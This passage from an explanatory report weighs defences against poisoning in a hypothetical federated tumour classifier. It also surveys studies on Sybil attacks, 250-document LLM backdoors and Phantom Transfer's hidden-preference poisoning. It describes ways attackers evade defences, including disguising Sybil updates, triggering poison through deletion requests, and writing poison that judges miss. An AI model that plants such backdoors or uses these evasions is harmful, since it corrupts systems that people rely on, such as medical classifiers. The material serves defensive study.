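| Trained without the poison | 95.9 / 0.0 | 95.8 / 0.0 |

Potion worked well at 2% but ruined the model at 10%, while CUTS stopped the backdoor both times but reduced accuracy considerably. If the hospitals use such a method while they prepare to retrain, they should check the model's ordinary accuracy as well as its response to the white square.

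### Keeping records for repair and deleting patients' data

The hospitals can find affected models without keeping any scans, because the search needs only hashes and pointers. Retraining needs the scans, and FedRecover needs the stored updates. Keeping either can conflict with a patient's right to have data deleted. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that strict interpretations of this right extend to models trained on the data. If a patient at H1 withdraws consent, H1 can delete the scan, but the server may still hold 2,000 updates that H1 computed partly from it.

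Anyone who steals the stored updates may also be able to reconstruct scans. Cao and colleagues argue that storing updates adds no risk if an attacker already controls the server during training, because that attacker sees every update anyway. They acknowledge that it may add risk if someone breaks in after training. With secure aggregation, the server has no individual updates to store.

Each hospital could instead store its own past updates and compute its own estimates, though nobody appears to have tested this. The formula uses only that hospital's updates and the shared models, so the hospitals could send their estimates through secure aggregation. They would avoid most of the computation but still have to exchange messages in every round.

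UTrace still works after the scans are deleted. Rose and colleagues wanted this because privacy law may force data owners to delete them. But its stored gradients can only help identify H9, not rebuild the classifier. The hospitals therefore need to decide how long to keep scans and updates. If they delete the updates after a year and discover the backdoor in the second year, they will have to retrain in full on whatever scans remain.

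Fulfilling a deletion request can also trigger an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds poisoned records that together have almost no effect, then asks for some of them to be deleted. Once the operator retrains the model without those records, the remaining ones take effect. The hospitals should therefore test a model again after every deletion, even one that looks like a routine privacy request.

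## What poisoning passes both the records and the votes?

The hospitals can repair the classifier only after someone notices that it misbehaves, and the earlier checks miss some poisoning because the signatures are valid, the hashes match and the participants agree with one another. An attacker can evade the checks by keeping deviations within the normal variation among honest participants, running several of the participants, contaminating something they all use, adding too few records to affect any percentage, or supplying poison that looks like ordinary data.

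### One party with many accounts

Voting relies on each participant being a separate party. Identities that one party secretly runs are called Sybil identities. In the earlier example, six false registrations gave the attacker half the votes.

In 2002, Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that computers that know one another only through messages can't realistically rule this out unless a trusted authority checks identities. Without one, two accounts can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something a single party couldn't do, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. A typical puzzle asks for numbers that, when hashed together with a given random value, produce a hash ending in a set number of zeros. Finding them takes many guesses, but checking them takes one calculation. Such tests have several weaknesses:

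- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the smallest honest participant can pass as 50 participants.
- If accounts take the test at different times, one computer can pass it for any number of them.
- If members can vouch for newcomers, colluding members can vouch for accounts they have invented. Where two vouchers are enough, H9 and H10 can admit as many false hospitals as they like.
- If the eight honest hospitals test newcomers at different times and two vouchers are enough, even the weakest computer can pass as four hospitals.

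An attacker may need far less than a majority of the accounts. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a handwritten-digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit. They then added attackers who labelled images of 1s as 7s.

| Attackers | Other digits read correctly | 1s read correctly | 1s read as 7s |
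| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 89.4 | 60.7 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 88.8 | 0.0 | 96.2 |

Two attackers made up only a sixth of the participants, but they outnumbered the one honest participant that had any 1s.

### Penalising updates that are too alike

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a later version of this work, found that the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all failed once there were enough Sybils. Their own defence, FoolsGold, relies on Sybils with a common goal sending unusually similar updates:

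1. Add up each participant's updates over all rounds so far.
2. Calculate the cosine of the angle between every pair of totals. This is the pair's similarity.
3. If a participant resembles another that has an even closer match elsewhere, reduce the similarity between the two. This protects honest participants that happen to resemble a Sybil.
4. Give each participant a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, and rescale the weights so that the largest is 1.
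5. Replace each weight α with ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. Participants with an α below about 0.38 then count for nothing, and those above about 0.62 count in full.

Suppose H9 and H10 have a similarity of 0.95, and H3's highest similarity is 0.40, with H9. Step 3 multiplies that 0.40 by 0.40/0.95, reducing it to 0.17. If none of H3's other similarities is above 0.17 after this step, its weight before rescaling is 0.83, while H9's is 0.05. After step 5, H3 has full weight and H9 has none.

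FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority. In one test with only ten honest participants, it stopped 990 Sybils from making a model misread a digit. Most of the tests compared only the updates from one round and skipped the running totals. But FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's, and in one such test it penalised an honest participant instead. Multi-Krum has the opposite bias, since it favours updates that are close together. When Fung and colleagues combined the two, they stopped a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils at the same time.

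Sybils can also make their updates look less alike. If one adds a random list of numbers to its update and another subtracts the same list, the similarity falls but the sum of the updates stays the same. FoolsGold can counter this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's answers. An attacker who knows the method can send poison only when its accounts' similarity is low enough. In one example, this required at least ten Sybils for every honest participant with opposing data, which an attacker could easily create if accounts were free.

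The server also has to see individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. It must compare every pair of updates, which takes 45 comparisons for ten hospitals but almost 500,000 for 1,000 participants. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises this growth and adapts the idea to training without a server, in a method called SybilWall.

### Checking who the participants are

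Hospitals have licences, so an authority can check who they are. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) built a system in which a licensing board or similar body signs a credential for each hospital. A program on a blockchain accepts updates only from hospitals with valid credentials. They tested the system on predicting in-hospital deaths, using real patient records divided among ten simulated hospitals.

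Robust aggregation rules withstood a minority of Sybils but failed when half of the participants were Sybils trained on real records with flipped labels. FoolsGold stopped Sybils that sent similar updates but not those that varied them. The credential check kept accuracy normal even when Sybils made up 60% of participants, and added about 1% to training time on a local machine. This result follows almost directly from the design, because a Sybil without a credential can't contribute. The check depends on the authority being honest and keeping its signing key safe.

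The credential check would admit H9 and H10 because they are real hospitals. When Tertulino and colleagues had hospitals with valid credentials flip their own labels, the check alone didn't help, but following it with the median did. The median relies on an honest majority, so it needs the check to ensure that ten accounts belong to ten different hospitals.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that a certifying authority needs a manual or in-person process to make sure each party gets only one certificate, and must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. This work is manageable for ten hospitals but hard for a million phones.

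### Charging for entry

Open projects often require each new account to do some computing or put down a deposit instead. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tested both with 300 Sybils making up 30% of a network, whose participants voted on whether to accept a new model. The vote matched the correct decision 62.8% of the time when each new account had to solve a puzzle that took five seconds of processor time, and 47.6% of the time when votes were weighted by a fixed deposit. Solving the puzzles for all 300 Sybils would take an attacker only 25 minutes on one processor.

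The paper's own method, which weights votes by past contributions, was right 84.2% of the time. However, Tertulino and colleagues say that in such schemes a patient attacker can build a good reputation before attacking, and new honest members start without one.

Deposits work better against participants who cheat for money than against saboteurs. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) argues that splitting one contribution among many accounts is unprofitable if the deposit for each account is at least as large as its basic reward. But someone who wants a tumour classifier to fail may be willing to lose the deposits.

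Ordinary lineage records don't expose Sybils, because ten valid signatures show only that someone used ten keys. The records would help if they also named the licensed institution behind each key and the contractors with access to its data. The hospitals could then see that one contractor works for both H9 and H10, and treat their agreement as weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected hospitals.

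### When every honest hospital has the same poison

Suppose all ten hospitals are honest and buy the same labelling program, but its supplier has planted a fault that makes it label any tumour scan containing a white square as "clear". Each hospital has 40 of these mislabelled scans. The data from the ten hospitals look alike, so the discrepancy filter keeps them all. In federated training, all ten updates contain the same backdoor, so their median does too. If each hospital trains its own model instead, the models vote 10 to 0 for the wrong answer on a tumour scan with a white square. The hospitals can't catch the fault by testing on their own scans either, because the same program labelled those.

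A shared public dataset or downloaded model can have the same effect. The certificates the NSA wants from suppliers cover only known problems, so the maker of the labelling program could sign one in good faith if an intruder had planted the fault.

Lineage would help a good deal more here if each label's entry recorded the program and version that produced it, because the hospitals could then count independent sources instead of participants. Suppose six hospitals use program A, two use program B, and two have radiologists label every scan. The ten hospitals then have three sources of labels. If A is faulty, its six hospitals win an ordinary vote, but grouping the scans by label source shows that A's labels differ from both B's and the radiologists'. The hospitals would still need biopsies to find out which labels are right, since B and the radiologists could share a mistake.

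If all ten hospitals use A, the records show only that the hospitals have nothing independent to compare it with. The hospitals then know they need radiologists to label some scans without the program, including scans with unusual marks. If someone later discovers the fault, the records also show which labels to replace.

Records of when each hospital downloaded a dataset can also help against split-view poisoning. A hospital that downloaded an image before an attacker changed it will have a different hash from one that downloaded it afterwards. If all the hospitals downloaded it after the change, their hashes will match and the poisoned image will pass.

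### When 250 documents are enough

Many checks look for a noticeable share of bad data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a backdoor can need roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, so the poisoned share can shrink as the dataset grows.

The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted it as successful if perplexity, which is higher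 for less predictable text, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The pattern also held in smaller experiments. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, planting a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the backdoor's success.

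The study doesn't show that 250 documents would give an attacker a dangerous backdoor in a finished chatbot. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive later safety training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. In their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

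Even so, the result is a problem for checks based on shares. H9's 200 altered scans, 2% of its data, already pass the discrepancy filter. If image classifiers behave like these language models, giving every hospital 100 times as many honest scans would shrink that share to 0.02% without weakening the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that attackers could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset, by editing Wikipedia. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model.

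Partition-and-vote may do better because it reduces the number of poisoned documents each model sees. If a hash spreads 250 poisoned documents over ten models, each gets about 25, and even 100 weren't enough in the study. The attacker would need about 2,500 to give each model 250. This is an estimate, not a certificate. Each model would also learn from only a tenth of the text.

Lineage would help more with cleanup than prevention. If all 250 documents came from one website, a record of their addresses would let investigators remove everything from that site once they suspected it. But nothing in the record would look unusual before training. If the attacker put one document on each of 250 sites, there would be no cluster to find even after training.

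### Poison that looks like ordinary data

In the study by Souly and colleagues, anyone who opened a poisoned document would have seen the gibberish. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison with no visible sign in the text. They fine-tuned language models on questions with short, harmless-looking answers, and the models came to favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

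The researchers tried 11 defences that work on the data, including removing a random 10% of the examples for comparison. Others looked for unusual word frequencies, asked a language model to pick out suspicious examples, or searched for odd clusters in numerical summaries of the text. Another used a different model to paraphrase every answer. Some defenders had far more information than they would in practice. For example, the researchers told one language-model judge exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted.

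The table shows the percentage of times GPT-4.1 named the promoted subject when asked for its favourite. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

| Subject | 10% removed at random | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

No defence consistently removed the effect. Paraphrasing reduced it most in this table, but not enough. The informed judge flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, although such judges caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. A classifier trained on actual examples of the poison eliminated the effect for Stalin in a smaller model, but for the other subjects that model still named the favourite 34% to 56% of the time. The researchers saw nothing wrong with the poisoned examples, but they didn't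 formally test whether human reviewers would.

Questioning the trained model worked better in some cases. Direct questions led a judge to report that "something is off" in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. An automated audit hardly distinguished the attacked model from the clean one. Direct questions did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger, as did another audit that had the model complete suggestive sentences.

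Draganov and colleagues conclude that defenders need to combine provenance with audits of the whole dataset and the trained model. They tested filters and audits but not lineage records, so their argument for provenance is that the alternatives failed.

### Why the count mattered in one study and the share in the other

In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000, a 40% share in both cases. This result seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that the share hardly mattered.

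The kind of behaviour may explain the difference. If a trigger phrase appears only in poisoned documents, clean ones never show what should follow it, so adding clean text does little to weaken the link. A general preference, by contrast, affects answers to ordinary questions, and every clean example gives the model some practice at answering without it. Neither study tested this explanation directly. *Phantom Transfer* includes a version with a trigger, but the comparison of shares used the version without one.

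The experiments also differed in scale. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean fine-tuning data a hundredfold, whereas this comparison only doubled the dataset. Most of the *Phantom Transfer* datasets were entirely poisoned, a much larger share than an attacker with one source among many could supply. Limiting how much any one source contributes might therefore weaken a hidden preference, but it would do little against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents.

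### Recording which model wrote the data

The poisoned answers in *Phantom Transfer* came from another language model. Developers often train on such synthetic data. A lineage record could list the model and version that wrote each example, who ran it, and who filtered or edited the result. Someone who later distrusted a supplier could find all of its text, including paraphrased versions, which no longer match the original hashes.

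A record of which model wrote the data wouldn't be enough to identify the poison, because the same models also wrote the clean data that the researchers used for comparison. Excluding text written by close relatives of the model in training wouldn't be enough either, because data written by Google's Gemma-3 affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1. By contrast, an earlier attack of this type had mostly failed between different model families.

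A developer could accept synthetic data only from suppliers who sign a full record of how they produced it. That would keep out poisoned data from anonymous sources and give investigators someone to question. But a supplier can leave details out or pass off synthetic text as human writing, and a hash of the text can't reveal either. An honest supplier may not know that an intruder changed the settings on its server. The developer would still have to test the trained model, without knowing which preferences to test for.
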